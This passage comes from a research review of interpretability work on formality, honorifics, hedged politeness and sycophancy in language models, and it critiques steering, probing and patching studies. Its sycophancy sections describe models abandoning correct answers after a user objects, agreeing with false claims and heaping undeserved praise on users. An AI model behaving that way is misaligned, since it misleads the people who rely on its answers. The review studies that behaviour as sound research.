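The feature is unreliable even as a detector of talk about manners. Its top example is about a "rude awakening" in the property market. It also activates more strongly on the first three letters of "rudder" (18.6) than on "respectful" (14.8), and it activates on the start of the Czech word for "political", so it seems to depend partly on spelling. A researcher who searched for politeness by label could easily pick this feature, steer with it, and get a model that talks about etiquette.

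A safer method starts from pairs of sentences that differ in one property. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study that did this for six levels of language, from phonetics to pragmatics. The researchers scored each feature on how well it matched the property and how well changing it controlled the model's output. GPT-2's manners feature might do reasonably well on both scores if the paired sentences differed only in whether they mentioned manners.

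### Slang in three languages

A March 2026 paper is probably the most detailed study so far of formality inside a model. The researchers used ready-made sparse autoencoders at layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, to test whether any features respond to informal language in general. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features.

They collected 10,653 sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian from film subtitles, social media and other existing collections. Every sentence contains a target word with both a literal and a slang sense, as "sick" has in "a sick child" and "a sick beat". A feature that only detects the word "sick" would be active in both, so it would not count as a feature for slang. The researchers gave each feature i a score:

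Δ_i = P(i is active | slang use) − P(i is active | literal use)

For example, feature 35440 at layer 20 is active for 59.9% of the English slang uses and 7.8% of the literal ones, a score of 52.1 percentage points. It scores about 21 points in Hebrew and 27 in Russian.

This design handles the problem of single words well, but it deals less well with their context. "A sick beat" tends to appear in conversations about music, and the sentence around it is likely to be casual too. The model's activation at the target word can carry information about the topic and the tone of the preceding words, so a high score could reflect either of these or the slang sense itself. The Hebrew and Russian samples also contain only 18 and 15 target terms, compared with 130 in English, although Hebrew supplies more than half of the sentences.

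The researchers then looked for features that were among the 100 highest-scoring in all three languages. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they compared the overlap they found with a permutation baseline, which estimates how much to expect if the labels were meaningless. They describe the shared core as small but highly robust, and add that much of the signal for informality is in features specific to individual languages.

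The exact size of the core is unclear. The researchers list nine shared features at layer 20, but their control experiment used random sets of 20 features, which they said matched the size of the core. A revised version of the paper changes this number to 10. The list of nine also conflicts with the paper's scores for each language. It gives the top feature an average of 42.6 points, but the highest score of any feature was 52.1 in English, 22.0 in Hebrew and 42.0 in Russian, so no average could exceed 38.7. The list also omits feature 93521, which the researchers elsewhere treat as one of the two strongest shared features. These may only be clerical errors, but they leave some doubt about which features the researchers used in later experiments.

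The researchers also measured whether the slang features point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.069 between two slang features and 0.002 between a slang feature and a random one. They describe the slang features as a geometric "island" because of this difference, but a cosine of 0.069 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, so the features are still nearly perpendicular. The features look more like a loose collection of cues than a single direction for informality.

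### Steering formality in nine languages

To test whether the features affect what the model writes, the researchers averaged the directions of the shared features, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple of it at every token the model generated. They used six strengths from −150 to 100, where positive values should make the text less formal. At each strength, the model completed 20 openings, such as "The presentation was", in nine languages, producing about 1,080 completions in total. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each completion's formality from 0 to 1.

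| Language | Supplied data for finding the features? | Correlation between steering strength and formality |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | No | −0.75 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.74 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.73 |
| English | Yes | −0.70 |
| German | No | −0.69 |
| Thai | No | −0.59 |
| Hindi | No | −0.55 |
| Amharic | No | −0.37 |
| Georgian | No | −0.35 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that formality fell in a straight line as the strength rose. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in formality that follows such a line, about 57% in Japanese and 12% in Georgian. Across the six languages that supplied no data, average formality dropped from 0.63 at the most formal setting to 0.23 at the most informal.

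The controls are good. Adding a large enough vector of any kind can damage a model's writing, and a judge might mistake damaged text for casual text. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in English and German with five random sets of features. The random sets produced average correlations of 0.01 and −0.06, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared features in the same test. They also checked that the completions stayed coherent, and found that about 90% remained in the intended language. When the model switched languages, it nearly always switched to English.

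In a stricter test, they steered English with features that ranked in the top 20 for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. The correlation was still −0.72, and the corresponding tests in Hebrew and Russian both gave −0.77. This is the study's best evidence that Gemma's representation of informality is partly shared between languages, because an English slang detector could have produced the English result only if it ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for English. The steered texts also contained slang that exists only in their own language, so the model was not just translating English expressions.

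### Informality, slang or a kind of speaker

The study provides clear but partial causal evidence. Adding the shared direction is enough to make Gemma's writing less formal, and subtracting it makes the writing more formal. The study doesn't show whether the model relies on this direction when it writes casually without intervention. The researchers found the features while the model was reading slang, tested them while it was writing, and left activation patching to future work. Removing the features while the model answers a chatty user, and checking whether its replies become more formal, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

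Decodability is less certain than the steering results might suggest. Feature 35440 is active for only 24% of the Hebrew slang uses, though a classifier that combined all the shared features might do much better. Comparing the same words in two senses already serves partly as a control task.

The words that the features promote give another reason to doubt that they are specific to informality. The researchers found these words by multiplying some of the feature directions by W_U, the matrix that turns activations into word scores. The top ten for feature 35440 include "dudes", "homie", "rappers" and "streetwear", which are informal but also suggest a speaker who is probably young, American and interested in hip-hop. Another feature, among the strongest for Russian, promotes "awesome", "amazing", "terrific" and "gorgeous", which have more to do with enthusiasm than with register. Because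 the judge scored only formality, the experiment cannot show whether steering also made the imagined speaker younger or more excited. If it did, the direction might be closer to a social type than to a level of formality, although speakers often link the two.

The result generalises well across languages, except in Georgian and Amharic, where it is weak. However, it comes from one model and from layers chosen because autoencoders already existed for them. The researchers add that the model's vocabulary seems to favour English, so the shared representation may be more English-centred than neutral.

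They also acknowledge that slang and informal register differ. Slang is short-lived vocabulary that marks group membership, while informal register is a broader, more stable way of speaking that often shows in looser sentence structure. Someone who says *akete kurenai?* to a friend is speaking informally without using slang. The researchers reply that features they found through slang also changed the formality of whole completions. This is a fair point, but the changed completions often contained slang, so some of the drop in formality may have come from slang words. Counting contractions, sentence fragments and plain verb endings separately from slang would show how much.

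Japanese had the strongest correlation of the nine languages, but a single formality score also loses the most information in Japanese. A lower score could mean that Gemma moved from *degozaimasu* to *desu* or *da*, dropped its honorific verbs, or kept both *degozaimasu* and the honorific verbs but added slang.

None of this identifies politeness, which is different from formality. "You're nearest, be an angel and get the window" is informal but polite, while "Kindly refrain from contacting me again" is formal but unfriendly. A direction that made every reply more formal would therefore make some replies less polite.

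### What models do with honorifics

Honorifics are a better test of whether a model represents respect, because the right form depends on who is speaking about whom. Early work on this was behavioural. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023) gave GPT-3 a plain Japanese sentence and a statement of which people the speaker uses honorifics for. The model had to change the verb if the relationships called for it. Some Japanese verb forms elevate the person who acts and others elevate the person acted upon, so the model had to work out each person's role in the sentence as well as their standing.

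After training on 273 examples, GPT-3 got 99% of simple sentences right. It got 45% right when the word order changed, 33% when one clause sat inside another, 23% with indirect speech and 29% with direct speech. Sekizawa and Yanaka conclude that the model generalised to complex sentences except for those with direct speech, but this is hard to accept when all four of these scores are below half. What the model learned about simple sentences seems not to have carried over well.

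The most interesting failures involve direct speech. In one item, the speaker reports that Takahashi says "Kimura is going home". The speaker looks up to Kimura, but Takahashi outranks him and does not use honorifics for him. Since the quoted words are Takahashi's, the verb inside the quotation marks should be plain. GPT-3 kept the honorific verb, as if Takahashi's words had to show the reporting speaker's respect for Kimura. The honorific would have been correct without the quotation marks. More training examples lowered the score on direct speech, which had been 37% for a version of the model trained on only 117 examples.

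With instructions alone and no extra training, GPT-3 got 21% of the simple sentences right. It usually just added the *-mas-* ending, which does not elevate the person the sentence is about. Sekizawa and Yanaka recognise that this may have been a reasonable response to a vague instruction, because the prompt asked only for a "proper honorific sentence". Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The quotation test is still worth using in work on activations, because a feature that tracks formal vocabulary could not pass it.

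Honorifics can also change the content of a model's answer. *The Honorific Effect* (2024) varied the Japanese forms of address in requests for physics explanations and compared the answers of six models. For every model, the answers differed significantly between forms of address on two measures of text similarity. ChatGPT 3.5 mentioned conservation of energy 18 times when the request used a name with no honorific and 5 times when it used the very respectful *-sama*. But some of the variation is unrelated to respect. The same model used the word "vector" 8 times when the suffix *-kun* was in kanji and 2 times when it was in hiragana, a different script. Part of any gap between *-sama* and no honorific could come from such noise or from the model's response to unfamiliar spellings.

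There is little evidence on how models represent honorifics internally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes Korean features that become more specialised in deeper layers. Features for particles and word parts appear first, followed by features for verb endings that mark tense or politeness around layer 9 and features for honorifics at layer 10. This ordering is plausible, but it depends on interpreting what activates each feature. Korean speakers, like Japanese speakers, use different forms to show respect for the listener and for the person they are talking about, and a label such as "honorifics" does not specify which of these a feature tracks.

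The most direct study of a model's internals, though a small one, is Braun's (2026) *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, which examined TinySwallow-1.5B, a 28-layer Japanese model. Braun wrote 56 items on honorifics, each with two scenarios that call for different registers, and trained a probe on the activation at the prompt's last token. The probe's accuracy peaked at 96% in layer 15, compared with 64% for a random direction.

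At that position, the model has not yet produced an honorific, so the probe recovers information about the situation in the prompt, such as whether the listener is a client's manager or a friend. This information is close to the distance and power terms in Brown and Levinson's formula, and a model would need it to choose the right form. But the scenarios have to describe the relationship in words, so a probe could do well by detecting words like "client". Braun did not run a control task that would rule this out.

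Braun checked whether the model's preferences followed the scenario by comparing the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. The model preferred the correct one in 55% of the 56 items under one scenario and 34% under the other, when guessing would give 50%. Braun still treats honorifics as his clearest success, because the preferred continuation changed with the scenario in 93% of items. That figure is inconsistent with the other two. If the correct answer changes with the scenario, the model's preference changes only when it is right in both scenarios or wrong in both. With 31 correct answers in one scenario and 19 in the other, this can happen in at most 44 items, or 79%. If the same continuation is correct in both scenarios, the maximum is 50 items, or 89%.

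The probe's accuracy in this study, however, was a poor guide to what the model could do. Besides honorifics, Braun tested indirect refusals, dropped subjects, and verb pairs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but differ in whose point of view the speaker takes. The probe did best on honorifics and refusals, where the model chose the correct continuation least often. For the verb pairs, the model preferred the correct continuation in 82% and 77% of items, although the probe found nothing. Braun suggests that the model works out this contrast while generating its answer. The sample may also have been too small for the probe to find the pattern.

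Braun describes a method for steering honorifics but did not test it. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to patch or steer a model's honorifics directly. Sekizawa and Yanaka's sentences would suit such an experiment well. A researcher could patch the activation at "Kimura" from a context in which the speaker respects him into one in which the speaker does not, and see whether only the verb about Kimura changes. If every verb in the sentence became more formal, the patch would have carried something broader than respect for him.

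### The hedging that needs an explanation

A complete account would also have to explain why models are polite in the particular ways they are. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives the best description of this behaviour. In its scenarios, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on work such as a presentation, which the speaker has privately rated from zero to three hearts. In some scenarios the speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, while others state no goal.

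In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", and Zhao and Hawkins compared their choices with those of people in an earlier study. GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's had a correlation of only 0.11. Both people and the best-fitting open model favoured "It wasn't terrible" for poor work when the speaker wanted to be honest and kind. But models sometimes softened their answers even when the only goal was to be accurate.

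In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) wrote their own replies. Two language models sorted the strategies into Brown and Levinson's categories, and Zhao and Hawkins corrected the labels by hand. As the work got better, people used more positive politeness, such as compliments, and less negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness. The models also complimented good work more, but they kept hedging. A person might tell a friend "I loved it", where a model would write something like "I thought it was perhaps one of your stronger talks". Zhao and Hawkins worry that people will read such hedged praise as weaker than intended.

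The evidence for a difference is solid, but the difference is not large. On a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical, the human and model strategies were 0.023 apart. A separate group of evaluators preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between preferred and rejected replies. The models hedge more than people do, but it is less clear that this bothers readers.

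Zhao and Hawkins reasonably suggest that the hedging comes from training models to be harmless, but their second experiment could not test this because all three models had been through further training of this kind. The first experiment included base models, which have learned only to predict text, but its list of eight short replies left little room for hedging. In that experiment, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B matched people about as well as its trained counterpart (0.65 and 0.66), while further training raised Llama-3.1-70B's match from 0.66 to 0.73.

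No published study appears to explain this pattern from a model's activations. The work on slang does not explain it, because hedging and formality can vary separately. Zhao and Hawkins found that people tended towards casual words such as "awesome" and models towards "excellent". Steering a model towards informality might well change "perhaps an excellent talk" to "perhaps an awesome talk", leaving the hedge in place.

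A researcher could run this experiment on an open model such as Llama. She would subtract the model's mean activation on unhedged praise from its mean activation on hedged praise of the same work, then measure how far the activations of the base and trained versions lie along that direction just before they reply. A much larger value in the trained version would support the training explanation. She could then remove the direction from the activations while the model comments on good work and on bad. If the praise lost its hedges and the criticism became harsh, the model would probably be using the same representation to hedge praise and soften criticism.

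## Can deference to the user be told apart from other agreement?

A user asks a model whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly says humans. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", the model apologises and switches to the Stegosaurus. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have studied it inside models more than any other form of deference.

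Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, use this example and measure sycophancy as a rate:

sycophancy rate = (correct first answers that turn wrong after the objection) ÷ (all correct first answers)

Gemma-3-4B, a small open Google model, kept a correct answer after the objection on 31% of the questions and abandoned one on 21%. It therefore abandoned about 40% of its correct answers (21 out of 52). This rate excludes a further 11% of questions, on which the objection led the model to correct a wrong answer.

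Because the rate depends only on whether the answer changed, it also leaves out most of what anthropologists mean by deference, the display of respect for another person's standing. A student who respectfully corrects her professor about the date of a poem and one who curtly tells him to look it up would both count as not sycophantic. The user in these tests usually has no particular standing to respect. An objection is also some evidence of a mistake, so a model that changes its answer may be treating the user as well informed rather than important.

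Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) varied the user's standing in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, which challenged two small models with four scripted objections. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 49.7% of the time after a bare "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time when the user claimed to be an expert in the field. Llama-3.2-1B switched about equally often in both cases (37.8% and 37.2%), but 52.4% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. If these models were deferring to standing, claimed expertise should have had more effect than the bare objection. However, a one-sentence claim to expertise is a weak sign of standing, and the objections differ in other ways.

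Even counting changed answers is difficult. Aamir and Bin Adil found that a program searching each reply for the correct answer missed many reversals. If the correct answer is Mars, for example, the reply "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". Using a language model as the judge instead raised the measured reversal rates by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

### Steering a few attention heads

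Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the feed-forward outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, supported accurate probes. The labelled dialogues include the model's second answer, so a probe applied at the end of a dialogue could do well just by detecting "My apologies".

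The researchers then pushed activations away from the direction each probe had found. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the sycophancy rate depended heavily on where they intervened.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
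| Probe direction, feed-forward outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The Llama result is convincing, but the Gemma result is much weaker than it looks from the percentages. All of the paper's figures fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Llama abandoned 21 of 84 correct first answers with head steering and 44 of 85 without it. Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 with steering and 35 of 86 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

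Genadi and colleagues also compared the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention over the whole dialogue. In a separate test, steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research improved its first and second answers but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Giving in to the user therefore seems partly separate from getting facts wrong.

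### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to follow the effect of a user's opinion through three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

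Patching between these two versions would mix up reading the user's opinion with choosing an answer, so the researchers made a third version with no opinion and the letters of two options swapped. The model's answer changes from D to B here too, but only because B is now correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches from the plain question into the swapped one had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. Patches into the version with the opinion began to work around layer 12. Some information about the opinion had therefore reached the last position of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

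The researchers traced this early signal to a small set of attention heads. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same on open-ended trivia questions, so the heads were not just tracking option letters.

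This is the best causal account of sycophancy so far, but it is not clear that these heads have much to do with deference. They may carry the user's opinion whatever the model does with it, and the model would need to register that opinion even to disagree respectfully. Accuracy on plain questions cannot settle this, because those questions contain no opinion. If the model could no longer say which answer the user preferred once the heads were disabled, the intervention would have worked by hiding the user's view from the model.

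Chen and colleagues also found that "Are you sure?", which proposes no alternative, works through a different set of heads, which suppress the model's original answer and promote a revised one. The Stegosaurus dialogue and a user who says "I believe the answer is (B)" both produce what researchers call sycophancy, but a direction found with one could easily fail on the other.

### Agreeing with true statements

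A steering direction that makes a model agree less with false claims might make it agree less with everything. To check for this, Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, such as a user who thought the Earth was flat and one who thought it was round. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee.

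The steering direction was a standard difference of means between activations recorded just before the model disagreed and just before it agreed. Without steering, the model agreed with about 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics and 96% of the true factual statements. The strongest steering tested that left the model coherent reduced agreement to 9% on the sycophantic topics and 72% on the true factual statements. The direction did not isolate sycophancy, since it also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. A test using only the false factual statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with them even without steering.

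Buchan also compared the model's activations for the two kinds of agreement, measured before the model replied. The main directions of variation in the two groups of activations overlapped by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both groups. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that this type of steering cannot target one without the other.

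The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The sycophantic topics are mostly matters of taste, while the true statements concern things like vaccines and the moon landing. The activations for the two groups would differ by subject even if the model agreed in the same way each time, and random splits mix the subjects together, so they don't control for this. A fairer comparison would use the claim that books are better than films, which is also a matter of taste. The model agreed with it 90% of the time but usually rejected the reverse, which suggests it wasn't just deferring to the user.

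Agreeing about tea also may not count as deference. The prompt told the model that it was "a friend having a casual conversation". When Buchan removed the friend role, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Agreeing with a friend's tastes is closer to Brown and Levinson's positive politeness than to respect for someone's rank.

### A direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict whether their two models would give way, using a direction in the activations at the last token before the second answer. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving way lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5, and they decided in advance that a usable direction had to reach 0.70.

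In a pilot with 52 dialogues from 13 questions, the direction for Qwen scored 0.81 on the dialogues used to find it, but 0.53 on questions not used to find it. An activation in this model has 1,536 numbers, so a direction can easily separate 52 examples by chance. With 355 dialogues, the best score on held-out questions was 0.58. For Llama it was 0.55, no better than with shuffled labels.

The same procedure found a direction for whether the user had objected, with a perfect score of 1.0 in both models. This shows that the method works, but it is an easy check because the objection is in the text. A harder check, such as predicting a choice the model has not yet written, would better test how weak a signal the method can detect.

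Despite this result, something inside these models determines whether they give way, because they always chose their highest-scoring token and so would always give the same second answer to the same dialogue. But the activation at the last token of the prompt fixes only the first word of the reply, which might be "I" whether the model goes on to apologise or to insist. The model may settle on an answer several words later. Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test the direction causally only if it reached 0.70, so they did no steering.

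### Separating agreement from praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that sycophancy has distinct parts. It separates sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, for example, the model might agree, disagree, or add that the user is brilliant. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

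In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, which is close to perpendicular. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along each direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. Averaged over layers, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the others by at most about 1.

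The steering results are weaker evidence than they appear that the two kinds of agreement are separate, because most of the selectivity came from the test's design. Without steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering it towards sycophantic agreement could not raise its agreement with true claims, and steering it away from genuine agreement could not lower its agreement with false ones. A single direction for agreeing with the user would have produced the same pattern.

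Two other results are more persuasive. Steering stayed selective after the researchers removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other two. The second result comes from TruthfulQA questions that weren't filtered for what the model knew. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3% and barely changed agreement with true claims. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims from 6.2% to 9.1%, and agreement with misinformation by only 0.9 points. These effects are small, but in this test the model's agreement could either rise or fall.

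Praise can be separated more clearly, partly because it is easy to detect in the wording of a reply. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model can do this without changing its position on anything, so a count of changed answers would miss it. But praise is a poor proxy for respect. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the user introduce himself as a mathematics professor at Caltech so that praise for simple subtraction could not be sincere, and a real professor might well find such praise patronising.

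In a newer study, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tried to separate the motives behind agreement by instructing Gemma-2 to act out three personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier using only the replies identified the persona 57.8% of the time, while probes identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, the instructions differed between personas, so the probes may have been detecting those differences. Without personas, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy, but the situations used to suggest each motive also differed in wording. Removing the directions associated with the motives from the activations changed the model's predictions by less than 7%. These results are evidence that the model represents the kind of agreement the prompt calls for, but much weaker evidence that it agrees for different reasons.

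### Borrowing a sceptic's activations

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with vectors that had nothing to do with it originally. Other researchers had made these persona vectors by comparing a model's activations when it played a role, such as Skeptic or Judge, with its activations as an ordinary assistant. Kelkar and colleagues added them to two larger models as they answered philosophy questions on which the user had stated a view. Their measure was

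sycophancy logit = log p(answer matching the user's view) − log p(other answer)

The benchmark was a targeted vector built from about 2,000 labelled questions with sycophantic and honest answers. The vectors for the three critical personas (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) averaged 68% of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. These persona vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, so they were not copies of it.

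The Qwen figure may greatly overstate the effect of the personas themselves. Random vectors of the same strength also lowered Qwen's score, by 0.76 on average, which is between a third and almost half of the personas' effect. The researchers say that part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. Random vectors did little in Gemma, so the 68% is stronger evidence that the personas matter.

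Philosophy questions also measure deference poorly, because a model that shares the user's view of knowledge gets the same score as one that gives way to it. Presenting both sides of each question, as Buchan did, would separate the two. Kelkar and colleagues did check whether the Skeptic and Judge vectors had made Qwen contrary about facts, and it handled all 16 of their true and false claims correctly. That is reassuring, but the test was very small. Personas such as Peacekeeper also did not reliably make the models more agreeable.

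### Why the results disagree

Model size probably isn't the main explanation for the failed search, even though that search used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the strongest separations came from one with 30 billion. Genadi and colleagues halved the rate in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the failed search differed from the successful ones in several other ways.

The point at which researchers read the activations seems to matter more. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of the model's reply, when the false answer was already in the text. In Llama-3.3-70B, their average AUROC was 0.98 at the final token and 0.62 two tokens earlier. Aamir and Bin Adil read activations before the reply began. Detecting deference in a finished reply is a different task from predicting it, and a direction could work well for one and be useless for the other.

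The choice of which component to steer also matters. Genadi and colleagues' probes on the residual stream were almost perfect, but steering there had little success. A signal from a few attention heads may be easy to detect in the residual stream but hard to change without disturbing what the other heads have added. Buchan suggests that this could explain his own result, and that steering individual heads might target sycophantic agreement where his direction could not. Nobody appears to have run his two-sided test on head steering.

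The remaining differences come from the definition of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between a model dropping its correction of a false claim and one leaving a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. Of the experiments above, Aamir and Bin Adil's is closest to the first and Kelkar and colleagues' to the second. A direction found for one behavior may not work for the other, and a model can do either without showing the user respect.

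### Respectful wording and a changed mind

Two examples from these papers suggest that respectful wording and yielding to the user can vary separately, though each is a single case. When Genadi and colleagues steered their model's attention heads, its reply still included "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then correctly repeated that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans. Kelkar and colleagues tested Gemma with a user who spoke as John Locke. Without steering, Gemma's reply called it an honour to converse with him. With the Skeptic vector, the reply included "I must respectfully disagree", but the model's recorded choice between the two answers did not change.

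The best systematic evidence is behavioural. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people on Reddit who described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Receptiveness means showing that one understands another person's view, whether or not one accepts it. The researchers had a language model rewrite human replies to be more receptive, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Yet the rewritten replies scored higher on common measures of "social sycophancy", which count behaviours such as validation and indirectness. A probe trained on labels from such measures could therefore detect tact rather than sycophancy.

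Isley and colleagues measured yielding on its own by giving models each conflict twice, once from the user's perspective and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference to the verdict, and higher scores mean the verdict shifted in the user's favour. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47. Telling it to be more receptive raised its score to 0.56. Having it reach a verdict first and then revise the wording made it much more receptive, but its score was only 0.48.

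The two can be separated, but asking for respectful wording can also shift the verdict. This may be because the model uses overlapping representations for both. It may also be because a reply that opens with sympathy makes a sympathetic verdict a more natural continuation, which would need no shared representation. Isley and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results cannot decide between these explanations.

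As of October 2026, no published study appears to separate respectful form from yielding on content inside a model. In a simple experiment, researchers could collect replies that hold firm respectfully, hold firm bluntly, yield respectfully and yield bluntly, then find one direction for manner and another for yielding. If steering the first made replies more respectful without changing more answers, and steering the second changed more answers without making replies more respectful, the two would be separate in the relevant sense. Japanese would suit the experiment well because a speaker can change the verb endings and honorifics without changing the claim about the T-Rex.

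No published work appears to have probed or steered sycophancy in a language other than English, either. Researchers have compared sycophantic behaviour across languages, in work cited by *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of tag questions. Aamir and Bin Adil plan to extend their experiment to Urdu, where speakers choose between three words for "you" according to closeness and respect. Even to ask "Are you sure?", a user would have to signal some relationship with the model.

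## Can interpretability explain how a model infers what a speaker implies?

A user who asks "Are you sure?" usually implies that the answer is wrong. A model that apologises has responded to what the user implied rather than to the literal question. Grice described informally how a hearer could work out such an implicature, but a researcher looking for this reasoning inside a model needs more definite quantities. The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, provides some of these quantities.

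### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose Ana tells Ben, "I've read some of the poems." This is strictly true even if she has read them all, but Ben will probably conclude that she hasn't. RSA derives his conclusion in three steps:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [1 if u is true in s, otherwise 0]

S1(u | s) ∝ L0(s | u)^α

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

Here s is a state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the state was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. L0 is a literal listener, who rules out only the states in which u is false. S1 is a speaker who prefers utterances that would lead L0 to the truth, and the rationality parameter α sets how strong that preference is. L1 is a pragmatic listener, who infers which states would have led S1 to say u.

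In the simplest case there are two equally likely states, two utterances ("some" and "all"), and α is 1.

| Quantity | Ana has read some but not all | Ana has read all |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

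If Ana has read only part of the book, "all" is false and she has to say "some". If she has read all of it, both utterances are true, but "all" would make the literal listener certain that she had finished, while "some" would leave him at a probability of 1/2. After normalizing these weights of 1 and 1/2, she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. When Ben hears "some", he compares a speaker who would certainly have said it with one who would have said it a third of the time, and assigns a probability of 3/4 to "not all". With α at 2, he would assign 5/6.

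Ben's conclusion depends on what else Ana could have said. If "some but not all" were a third option and just as easy to say, her probability of saying plain "some" would be 1/3 in both states, and Ben would again give each state a probability of 1/2. Many versions of RSA avoid this result by penalizing longer utterances.

### Which of these numbers could be in the activations?

The final 3/4 is the least informative number to look for, because a model could reach it simply from how often writers use "some" to mean "not all", without representing any of Ana's other options. The 1/3 is more informative. It is the probability that Ana would have said "some" if she had read everything, and a model that interprets her as RSA describes needs this probability or something equivalent.

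A researcher could test whether a model uses information about what else a speaker could have said by varying what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked every exam and says "some students passed" implies that some failed. If she has marked only half of them, she could not have said "all" anyway, so the implicature is much weaker. The researcher could train a probe to recover the speaker's probability of saying "some" across many such stories, then patch the activation from the half-marked story into the fully marked one. If the model then assigned a lower probability to some students having failed, but still treated "some" as ruling out "none", it would probably be using information about what else the teacher could have said.

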